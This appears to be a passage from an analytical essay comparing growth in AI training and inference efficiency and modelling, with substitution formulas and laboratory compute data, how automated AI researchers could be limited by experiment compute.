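At one extreme, doubling the quality of the algorithms halves the compute needed for a given capability at any scale, so a small experiment gains as much as a large one. At the other, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. A laboratory whose experiments stay at one size would reach that limit and gain nothing from further improvements. Real progress probably falls between these extremes.

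Better data might not have this limit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues cite a large comparison of training datasets in which the efficiency of most older web datasets differed by less than a factor of three, while the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. These training runs used 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, so the comparison doesn't show whether smaller runs gain as much.

### Whether figures near threefold describe the same thing

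Several estimates of annual progress are near 3-fold, but Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that they don't confirm one another. He considers three estimates, two of which concern training. These are Ho's estimate from 2024 (a halving time of about 8 months) and a guess of 4-fold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (a halving time of 6 months). The third, from *The Price of Progress*, concerns inference and is roughly 3-fold a year (a halving time of 7½ months).

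His objection to the first figure builds on the retraining experiments. If Transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs were ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, someone who used LSTMs as the baseline would measure a tenfold gain over the seven years, or about 1.4-fold a year, even if nobody had improved the algorithms in between. Byrnes believes that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, improvements to the learning algorithm have yielded less than a 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

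Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. When a company buys more chips, communication between them may mean it can use only 40% of their peak computing speed, down from 60%. If its engineers then restore 60%, Amodei might record a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But the company is only getting the full benefit of the chips it bought, which the growth of its compute already includes. Byrnes adds that usage can't exceed 100%, so such work can't keep producing exponential growth. He also admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

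He accepts the inference figure and thinks distillation explains most of it. As large models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and eventually a small model can do what once required a large one.

Ho's 2024 data included models of different sizes from the same years, which should in principle let the equation separate the effect of compute from that of software, but compute and time rose together so closely that it separates them poorly. Ho largely accepts the point about scale, although he doubts that scale and data together fully account for the measured gains.

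Amodei's figure was a guess about the current rate, and he put the 2020 rate lower, at 1.68-fold a year. Byrnes replies that Amodei's description of frequent small gains and occasional tenfold ones still implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years. Amodei may also have been counting better data. The retraining experiments cover only innovations up to 2023 and leave out several that have since become common.

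The dispute over distillation matters most for comparing training and inference efficiency. One objection is that small models should improve in a single jump when developers first adopt distillation, and then only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answers that a better teacher produces a better student of the same size, so the size needed for a given score keeps falling. This seems right up to the limit that Busbridge and colleagues found, where a model's size restricts the quality it can reach. But progress in inference then depends on ever better teachers. If those teachers improve mainly because companies use more compute to train them, part of the 3-fold gain in inference would slow or stop once a laboratory's stock of chips stopped growing.

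Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold fall. He guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. Without the hardware, this leaves a 100-fold fall, or 1.9-fold a year. He offers the split to show that his account could fit the measured total.

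### Why cheaper training also makes a model cheaper to run

The two efficiencies would be linked even without distillation. Chinchilla scaling uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so at six operations per parameter for each token, a model with *N* parameters takes

*training compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²*

A model's size grows with the square root of its training compute, and the cost of generating a token grows in proportion to the model's size. Gundlach and colleagues use the same relationship in their price study.

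Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes 5.9 × 10²³ operations. Better training methods then let it reach the same capability with a third of the compute. If it keeps the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the new model has about 40 billion parameters and trains on about 800 billion tokens. The smaller size cuts the compute needed to generate each token by a factor of 1.7, even though nobody has worked on inference.

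At that rate, faster serving, distillation and everything else need to contribute only another 1.9-fold to reach a 3.22-fold gain in inference efficiency. If training efficiency rose 6-fold a year, smaller models alone would make inference 2.4 times as efficient, leaving 1.3-fold for the other sources. At Ho's 10-fold rate, smaller models would account for almost the entire gain. Distillation and better serving surely contributed something between 2024 and 2025. So either training efficiency rose more slowly than 10-fold, or models of a given capability shrank by less than the square root of the training gain, or the 3.22-fold estimate for inference is too low.

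The square root holds only if better methods save parameters and training text equally. In the formula behind Chinchilla scaling, one part of the error falls as the model grows and another falls as it trains on more text. If a new method lets a model learn as much from a third of the text, the way to reach the old error with the least training compute is to keep the model the same size and use a third as much text. Training then takes a third of the compute, but running the model takes as much as before. If the method instead lets a model do as much with a third of the parameters, training and running the model each take a third of the compute.

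Epoch AI reports that when Ho and his colleagues divided past progress in this way, most of it came from using text more efficiently. They don't put much weight on this result, because the intervals were very wide and small changes to the fit sometimes reversed it. If the result is right, training gains have improved inference efficiency less than the square root suggests.

A developer can also use a gain in training efficiency to reduce inference compute by training a smaller model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute reduces inference compute roughly tenfold. At that rate, using a threefold training gain this way would cut inference compute by a factor of 1.7 to 3. The final model would then take as much compute to train as before, but the laboratory could still use the better method to run its experiments with less compute.

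Under the square-root rule, inference efficiency improves faster than training efficiency only if serving, distillation and similar methods contribute a gain larger than the square root of the training gain. If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, that threshold is about 1.7-fold a year, and the estimated contribution of 1.9-fold is only just above it.

### Comparing the rates

Inference appears to be far ahead when measured by raw prices, but those prices also reflect cheaper chips and thinner margins. The training estimates leave out both because they count arithmetic operations. If the cost of a task falls 13-fold a year while training efficiency rises 3-fold, the number of researchers per experiment grows 4.3-fold a year, and the number of experiments per researcher halves in less than six months. The 9- to 900-fold falls that Cottier and colleagues found in token prices could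 imply an even wider gap.

The table uses only estimates that exclude the effect of hardware. The last column divides a 3.22-fold gain in inference efficiency by each training estimate. A result above 1 means AI researchers become more numerous relative to their experiments, and a result below 1 means the opposite.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Interval | Yearly change in researchers per experiment |
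|---|---|---|---|
| **Inference** | | | |
| Open-weight prices, GPQA Diamond | 3.22 | 1.54–6.75 (90%) | – |
| Open-weight prices, AIME practice test | 3.28 | 1.36–7.89 (90%) | – |
| Energy measurements, Saad-Falcon and colleagues | 1.8 | not given | – |
| **Training** | | | |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) | 1.07 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2–40 (95%) | 1.07 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2–50 (95%) | 0.54 |
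| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2–50 (80%) | 0.32 |
| Scher's best guess, 2025 | 20 | 2–200 (80%) | 0.16 |
| Retraining experiments, largest runs | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 (sensitivity test) | 1.5 |
| Retraining experiments, 10¹⁶ operations | 1.3 | not given | 2.5 |
| Nanochat, using Byrnes's split | 1.9 | not given | 1.7 |

The central estimates fall on both sides of 1. With either 3-fold estimate, the number of experiments per researcher would halve in about ten years. With the retraining result for the largest runs, it would halve in about 19 months, and with Ho's best guess, it would triple every year. Using the energy measurements would lower every figure in the last column by almost half, and inference would then still be clearly ahead only with the result for the smallest retraining runs.

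The published intervals make it even less certain that inference is ahead. Tadepalli compares the 3.22-fold gain in inference with Ho's 2024 estimate for training, which is 2.7-fold before rounding. If we use the narrower of the two intervals for Ho's estimate and assume that the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the number of researchers per experiment grows 1.2-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.5. The chance that inference is ahead is then about 63%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the published intervals leave out some sources of error.

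Tadepalli concludes that the training and inference rates agree and combines them into a single estimate of efficiency progress. He gives half the weight to inference prices and splits the rest equally among Ho's 2024 estimate, the part of the retraining result that doesn't depend on scale, and an image recognition study that found a 2.5-fold gain a year. The combined rate is also about 2.5-fold a year. This is a reasonable way to estimate how fast AI systems overall become more efficient, but it assumes that training and inference improve at the same rate. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the inference data come from 2024 and 2025 and Ho's from 2012 to 2023.

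Removing the effect of hardware also doesn't make the two kinds of estimate fully comparable. The training estimates count operations, while prices reflect how long a chip is occupied. FlashAttention, which computes attention with less data movement, lowers inference prices and shortens training, but its effect on training isn't counted in the estimates because the number of operations stays the same. On unchanged chips, training efficiency measured in GPU-hours may therefore have risen faster than the table shows. Byrnes guesses that such tuning can still make a fixed setup around 3 times as efficient many months after the first version, though most of that gain comes only once.

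Both efficiencies look better than they are because the estimates leave out some training compute. The training estimates usually omit the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher, and the inference estimate omits the additional training that went into small models. Nobody has yet measured both efficiencies on the same models, over the same period and in GPU-hours on the same chips.

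## What laboratories report about AI-made savings and their use of computing power

Laboratories have reported several cases in which AI systems made AI software more efficient to run or train. These cases are too few to give a growth rate for either kind of efficiency, but each shows which use of compute benefited. Laboratories have also begun to disclose how many agents they run and, in part, how they divide their compute. With some assumptions, these figures give a rough idea of how much compute each automated researcher has for experiments today, and how much each would have if there were far more of them.

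### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name. An engineer supplies a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models propose changes to the program, the test scores each new version, and a database keeps the best versions along with some that work differently. The next prompts include a selection of these, and the models propose further changes.

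Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) that multiplies matrices in the training of its Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large matrices in blocks, and the block size affects how much time the chip spends moving data. Google's engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better one, using half of a set of matrix shapes taken from real use and timing each candidate on Google's own AI chips. The other half of the shapes served as a test. On average, the kernel ran 23% faster with the new rule than with the engineers' rule. The mathematical operation stayed the same, so there was little risk that Gemini would learn less well.

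Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%. Together with the kernel's speedup, this implies that the kernel had taken about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about that much.

For inference, AlphaEvolve made FlashAttention 32% faster in one heavily used model on GPUs, starting from code that a compiler had already optimized. The system compared every new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The paper does not report how much faster the whole model became. If attention had taken 30% of the model's running time, the model would have become about 8% faster.

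AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, compared with the old rule. This is like having 0.7% more machines, so it could help researchers and experiments equally.

All these figures come from Google itself, and its accounts differ on how much of the engineers' time AlphaEvolve saved. The paper reports that tuning the training kernel took days instead of several months, but Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement of the system that tuning had previously taken weeks.

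### Anthropic's training-code task

Google's code was already highly optimized, and less optimized code can leave room for much larger gains. According to a summary of a later DeepMind post by the developer site daily.dev, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of a Transformer.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

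Anthropic warns against treating these numbers as real-world training speedups, because they depend on how much the starting code can be improved. Code that does the same arithmetic can run 52 times faster only if the original used less than 2% of the chip's peak speed. Production code that already uses 40% could become at most 2.5 times faster. Claude may also have removed unnecessary arithmetic, but production code probably contains less of it. Comparing the two Claude models is more informative, since both worked on the same task.

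The savings in the test applied only to training the small model it used, and the article gives no corresponding figure for training Claude. Anthropic ran the test and checked the results automatically.

### OpenAI's serving costs

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) is mainly about inference. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, rewrote the kernels the company uses to serve its models. Together with the model's other kernel work, this cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

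The model also improved the small draft model that OpenAI uses for speculative decoding. It designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, then supervised training and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. So a laboratory may also use experiment compute to make inference more efficient.

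A 20% cost reduction gives 1.25 times as much work for the same money. If both gains applied to the whole cost of serving, the same money would buy about 1.4 times as much work. OpenAI doesn't give the costs before and after, or the period over which they fell, so these figures can't be converted to an annual rate. OpenAI used software to verify the kernels' results, but it reports no outside check of the savings.

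A day later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, would cost 80% less and the mid-range Terra 20% less. OpenAI said the cuts passed on its efficiency gains. But an 80% cut gives customers five times as many tokens for the same money, far more than the 1.4-fold gain explains. Part of the difference may come from distributing requests better across machines, which OpenAI says produced a large saving, though it gives no number. OpenAI may also have accepted a lower profit margin.

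If OpenAI also uses the new kernels and draft model to generate rollouts, they would make reinforcement-learning experiments cheaper as well.

### Faster code and better learning methods

Most of these savings come from code that does the same computation faster. An engineer can check such a change in minutes by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing their outputs and times. Some results can be checked with algebra alone, without training a model. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method known in the previous 56 years needed 49.

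A better learning method changes what the model learns, so researchers have to train a model to find out whether it works. If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, it takes about 21 GPU-hours to train a model with 500 million parameters, about the smallest size from which Reflection learned much. A model with 6 billion parameters takes 3,000 GPU-hours, and one with 70 billion takes about 400,000.

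Success with small models may not carry over to larger ones. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute, but Anthropic reports that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of production size.

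Learning methods are easier to test when the final model is small. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activity. The search closed about half the gap between the starting design's test error and the lowest possible error. A test that takes little computing power can still mislead, because a long search may find designs that exploit its weaknesses. The paper recommends tracking measures that the search doesn't optimize and making the test as hard to exploit as possible.

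Faster code can help training or inference, as Google's two kernels show, whereas better learning methods mainly help training. If automated researchers had little compute for experiments, they would probably find it easier to develop faster code than better learning methods. Inference efficiency could then rise faster than training efficiency, although none of these cases tests this idea.

### Self-reported productivity

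Laboratories also publish figures on how much work their staff do with AI, but these measure labor and are of little use for estimating inference or training efficiency. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees from its research teams was that output with Mythos Preview was about four times output without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

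METR, which measures what AI systems can do, suggests several reasons why the amount of code could grow faster than the value of the research (METR, 2026). AI systems may write more than twice as many lines for the same function. They may also speed people up more than 20-fold on code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

Anthropic estimated that Mythos had sped up its overall research and development by "well short of" a factor of two. METR points out that Anthropic's researchers could still have become more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on compute. The METR note includes a guess that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled.

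Outside researchers can check some of these claims. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. This figure covers one product and, again, measures labor.

Even a company's own evidence about its model's abilities can be limited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. It found that the claim was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model.

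Reports of successful projects usually leave out failed projects and the compute those projects used. They also rarely show what would have happened without AI. In one exception, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and Google reports that its ordinary design software independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

### How laboratories divide their compute

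Laboratories use compute mainly for final training, experiments, serving customers and running AI researchers, but public accounts combine some of these uses. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies about $0.5 billion for the final training of released models and up to $4.5 billion for experiments, although agents did little research that year. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of Claude, which leaves at most about a third for customers.

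Anthropic later published a breakdown of its compute by purpose. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the research that AI itself carried out. AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week, since otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total. If the compute for AI-driven research includes the agents' experiments, running the agents took only part of it.

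Based on OpenAI's figures, running agents seems to take a much smaller share of its research compute. Its median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices. If the company had 2,000 researchers and still spent $5 billion a year on research compute, as in 2024, each researcher would have about $10,000 of compute per working day, and agents would use about 6% of it. The true share could be higher if some researchers use agents far more than the median, or lower because the budget has almost certainly grown and customer prices include a profit margin.

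Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report more about automated research. They argue that researchers can't estimate how much additional research effort speeds up progress without knowing how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and running AI systems.

### A workforce of 20 million

Chan and colleagues get their figure of 20 million automated researchers at OpenAI by assuming 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. They vary this assumption tenfold in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

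The token count measures how much the models wrote in a working day, not the quality of their research. If an expert-level system needed ten times as much compute per token and five times as many tokens, the workforce would shrink from 20 million to 400,000.

Current models still fall short of experts in some ways. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Anthropic tested its models' judgment on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the human's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

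The estimate also counts all of OpenAI's inference capacity, which would leave none for customers. Agents also have to read input. In *TraceLab*'s records, the median call took in about four times as many new tokens as it generated. At that ratio, a researcher-day of 500,000 generated tokens would also involve processing about 2 million new input tokens.

Even if 20 million AI researchers were possible, each would have very little compute for experiments. If OpenAI spent $4.5 billion a year on experiments, the upper limit for 2024, it would have $12.3 million a day to divide among them. The table assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The last column shows how long each researcher would have to save up for one 21-hour test run of a model with 500 million parameters.

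| Tokens per researcher-day | Researchers | Experiment compute per researcher per day | Time to save up for the test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2 million | $6.16, or 3 GPU-hours | 7 days |
| 500,000 | 20 million | 62 cents, or 18 GPU-minutes | 68 days |
| 50,000 | 200 million | 6 cents, or 2 GPU-minutes | almost 2 years |

With the same budget, 2,000 human researchers would each have about 3,000 GPU-hours a day, enough for a daily test run of a 6-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's actual budget is probably much larger now than in 2024, but a fivefold increase would only shorten the 68-day wait to two weeks.

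A calculation that doesn't use the budget gives a similar answer. If a GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second across all the requests it handles, a researcher-day of 500,000 tokens takes a little over eight minutes of GPU time. A laboratory that gave experiments as many chips as researchers would have about eight minutes of GPU time for experiments per researcher-day, or 33 minutes if it gave experiments four times as many chips.

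A laboratory would have little reason to use its chips this way. If it started from the equal split and reassigned chips until each researcher had 100 GPU-hours of experiments a day, it could support about 55,000 researchers. Their own inference would take only 0.14% of the chips, so doubling inference efficiency would make room for only about 40 more.

### Agents already at work

Far fewer agents are at work today. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Running around the clock, they would fill 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day, less than half a percent of the 20 million researcher-days in Chan and colleagues' estimate.

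An agent's shift is also not equivalent to an expert's working day. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Mint reports that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each made one roughly every 80 seconds. At *TraceLab*'s median of 214 tokens per call, an agent would produce about 77,000 tokens in an eight-hour shift. This is within Chan and colleagues' range but well below their central figure of 500,000. The true number is probably higher, because a few very long answers can raise the average far above the median.

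These agents have far more experiment compute than the researchers in the 20-million estimate would have. The $5.93 billion that Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in half a year comes to about $360 per shift. If only a tenth of that paid for experiments, each shift would have 18 GPU-hours, about 60 times the amount in the table's middle row.

At OpenAI, too, the growing use of agents hasn't yet reduced the number of experiments each researcher runs. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* that experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 as use of Codex grew, and in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But the figure appears to count experiments per person, and OpenAI's agents now do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. If they did almost none at the start of 2025, total research labor per person has grown about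 fourfold, and experiments per person would have had to grow as much to keep up. The count also ignores the size of experiments, so part of the increase could come from dividing the same compute among smaller ones.

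## What growth models say a gap would do to research

A laboratory that gets ten times as many researchers but no more experiments will probably learn faster, though not ten times as fast. How much it gains depends on how easily research labor can replace experiments. Economists have a standard formula for such questions.

### Research labor and experiments in one formula

The constant-elasticity formula combines the two inputs into a single measure of research effort:

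*research effort = (a × labor^ρ + (1 − a) × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

Labor and experiments are measured as multiples of today's amounts, so research effort is 1 today. The weight *a* is the importance of labor at the start. If *a* is 0.5, 1% more of either input adds about 0.5% to research effort. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other, and is related to the elasticity of substitution by σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

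When σ is 1, ρ is 0, and each tenfold increase in labor multiplies research effort by the same factor, which is 3.2 with equal weights. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so labor^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows. With the number of experiments fixed, research effort then approaches a ceiling of (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ). For equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 6.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses this formula to estimate how fast AI software could improve if a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers but no additional chips. Epoch AI had argued that compute would soon stop such an acceleration, citing a study of US manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, progress could be at most about 6 times as fast as today, while at −0.2 it could be up to 32 times as fast. The last column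 of the table gives Davidson's limits, and the two columns before it apply the same formula to smaller increases in labor.

| σ | ρ | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Pace with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

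The value of ρ hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in labor but matters a great deal by the time labor has grown a thousandfold.

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Estimates from other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they usually come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold. Automation could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. The industry estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

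Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could run smaller experiments, stop them early and optimise every part of the software, and he doubts that this would speed up progress less than tenfold. This argument rests on his judgment of what such researchers could do, and he admits that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling. He gives a 10–40% chance that, on fixed hardware, software progress within a year could be worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

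A commenter beneath the essay raised a different problem. The formula treats both inputs alike, so if σ is low, adding compute without adding labor can also speed up research only up to a limit. The formula would imply that giving modern GPUs to a laboratory with today's staff and only an abacus would make its research just a few times faster. The commenter estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the number of researchers by three or four. With a low σ, labor should by now be almost the only thing holding research back. Companies should also be spending a smaller and smaller share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but they are spending a growing share.

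Davidson accepted this as a further reason to think ρ is above −0.2. But he thought the reason was weaker if the second input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because that number hasn't grown by orders of magnitude.

### Near-frontier experiments

The ceilings in the table assume a fixed number of experiments. Davidson points out that this number can grow even if compute is fixed, because better training efficiency lets a laboratory run more experiments at a given level of capability. In the formula, the ceilings are proportional to the number of experiments, so they double if training efficiency doubles.

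A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, meaning those whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest current training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs in 2024 and at most $4.5 billion on experiments. If each experiment cost 1% of the spending on final runs, the experiment budget would pay for at most about 900. Better algorithms wouldn't raise this number, because they would improve the models from experiments and final runs alike, and each experiment would still need 1% of the final runs' compute.

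If research needs near-frontier experiments, training efficiency doesn't affect the number of researchers per experiment. On a fixed stock of chips, that number grows as fast as inference efficiency, so at 3.22-fold a year it would more than triple annually, whichever of the conflicting estimates of training efficiency is right.

Davidson answers that a laboratory may be able to learn from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of its compute. He also notes that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments have been possible. If these experiments were a bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

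The second answer has two weaknesses. The number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for some of the missing experiments. Part of the measured progress may also have come from the growth of training runs, since switching from LSTMs to Transformers saves a greater share of compute in larger models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of progress.

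The first answer depends on how far laboratories can extrapolate. Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

*x × research compute / compute of the training run*

where *x* is 1,000 if experiments a thousandth the size of the full run are informative enough. A fixed *x*, however large, doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the number of experiments still can't grow. If AI researchers get better at extrapolating, however, *x* rises, and this has the same effect as a gain in training efficiency. Reflection's smallest useful models took less than a two-thousandth of the compute of a full-size test, so *x* can already be large for some questions. Nobody has measured whether it is growing, and it can't grow much for improvements that only show up at large scale.

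### How a laboratory would divide its compute

So far the laboratory has kept the same amount of compute for experiments, but it could also respond to a gap by moving chips between uses. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute to future research, and the other models take it as given. The formula still implies a best division, which is calculated below. This calculation doesn't come from any of the papers.

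Suppose the laboratory gives a share *s* of its compute to researchers and the rest to experiments. If *I* is inference efficiency and *T* is training efficiency, it has

*labor = s × I*

*experiments = (1 − s) × T*

At the best split, the last chip adds as much to research effort in one use as in the other:

*a × I^ρ × s^(ρ − 1) = (1 − a) × T^ρ × (1 − s)^(ρ − 1)*

Rearranging this, and replacing ρ with σ, gives the ratio between the two shares:

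*s / (1 − s) = constant × (I / T)^(σ − 1)*

Multiplying both sides by *I/T* gives the ratio between researchers and experiments:

*researchers per experiment = constant × (I / T)^σ*

So if σ is below 1, a laboratory whose inference efficiency grows faster than its training efficiency should give a smaller share of its chips to researchers, but it still ends up with more researchers per experiment. After two years, the hypothetical laboratory whose inference efficiency quadruples each year while its training efficiency doubles has improved the first 16-fold and the second 4-fold, a fourfold gap. The table shows what it should do if its initial even split was optimal at the time.

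| σ | Best share of compute for researchers | Researchers per experiment, relative to the start | Research effort with the old split | Research effort with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 2 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 80% | 16 | 9 | 10 |

With σ = 0.5, the laboratory cuts the researchers' share of its chips from a half to a third. The number of researchers per experiment doubles, but it would have quadrupled if the laboratory had moved no chips. Moving them raises research effort only from 6.4 to 7.1. Moving chips matters much more when σ is 0 and every researcher needs a fixed number of experiments.

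A laboratory can learn much faster even if each researcher has fewer experiments than before. In every row, research effort grows at least fourfold, which is how much training efficiency grows. But if training and inference efficiency had both grown 16-fold, research effort would have grown 16-fold too.

At the best split, the growth of research effort is an average of the two efficiency rates, weighted by their shares of the compute:

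*growth of research effort = s × growth of I + (1 − s) × growth of T*

If inference efficiency doubles twice a year and training efficiency once, research effort at first doubles 1.5 times a year, starting from the even split. If σ is 0.5, the researchers' share falls to a third after two years, and research effort then doubles 1.33 times a year. After ten years, the share is 3% and research effort doubles 1.03 times a year. Whenever σ is below 1, the growth rate of research effort tends towards the slower of the two efficiency growth rates, and further gains in the faster-growing efficiency eventually add almost nothing. If σ is above 1, it tends towards the faster rate.

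Better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, so for these the slower rate is zero and research effort stops growing. However, a laboratory that began with its chips split evenly between AI researchers and experiments could reach a ceiling twice as high as the one in Davidson's table by shifting nearly all of them to experiments.

### Two opposed estimates of substitution

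To find out which row applies, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They reasoned that a company reveals how easily it can replace labor with compute when the relative price of the two changes. Their first equation is

*log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)*

If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, the company keeps the same amount of compute per employee when σ is 0 and uses six times as much when σ is 2.58. The estimate from the data is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), because compute became far cheaper relative to wages and companies bought much more of it per employee.

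The second equation counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. It includes the size of the company's training runs, since each experiment takes more compute when those runs are larger. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the case in which labor can't replace experiments at all. Under the first equation, companies bought more compute because it was cheap, while under the second they needed more of it for each researcher because the experiments had grown.

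Whitfill and Wu don't choose between them. The first uses better data, but adding the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the first were right.

Both results rest on a very rough measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio of research to training compute, 1 to 3 for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Denain and Wu's later estimate for the same company and year allows a ratio as high as 9 to 1. An error that is the same every year does no harm, because the constant absorbs it. A ratio that changed over time would bias both estimates. The second would be affected more, because it is meant to measure how companies trade labor against near-frontier experiments, and a fixed ratio means that the number of those experiments never varies in the data.

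The first result is also less robust than it seems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, σ fell to 0.89. That is below 1, which implies a ceiling, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, the ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace. Using only data since 2020, the first estimate was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could also be below 1.

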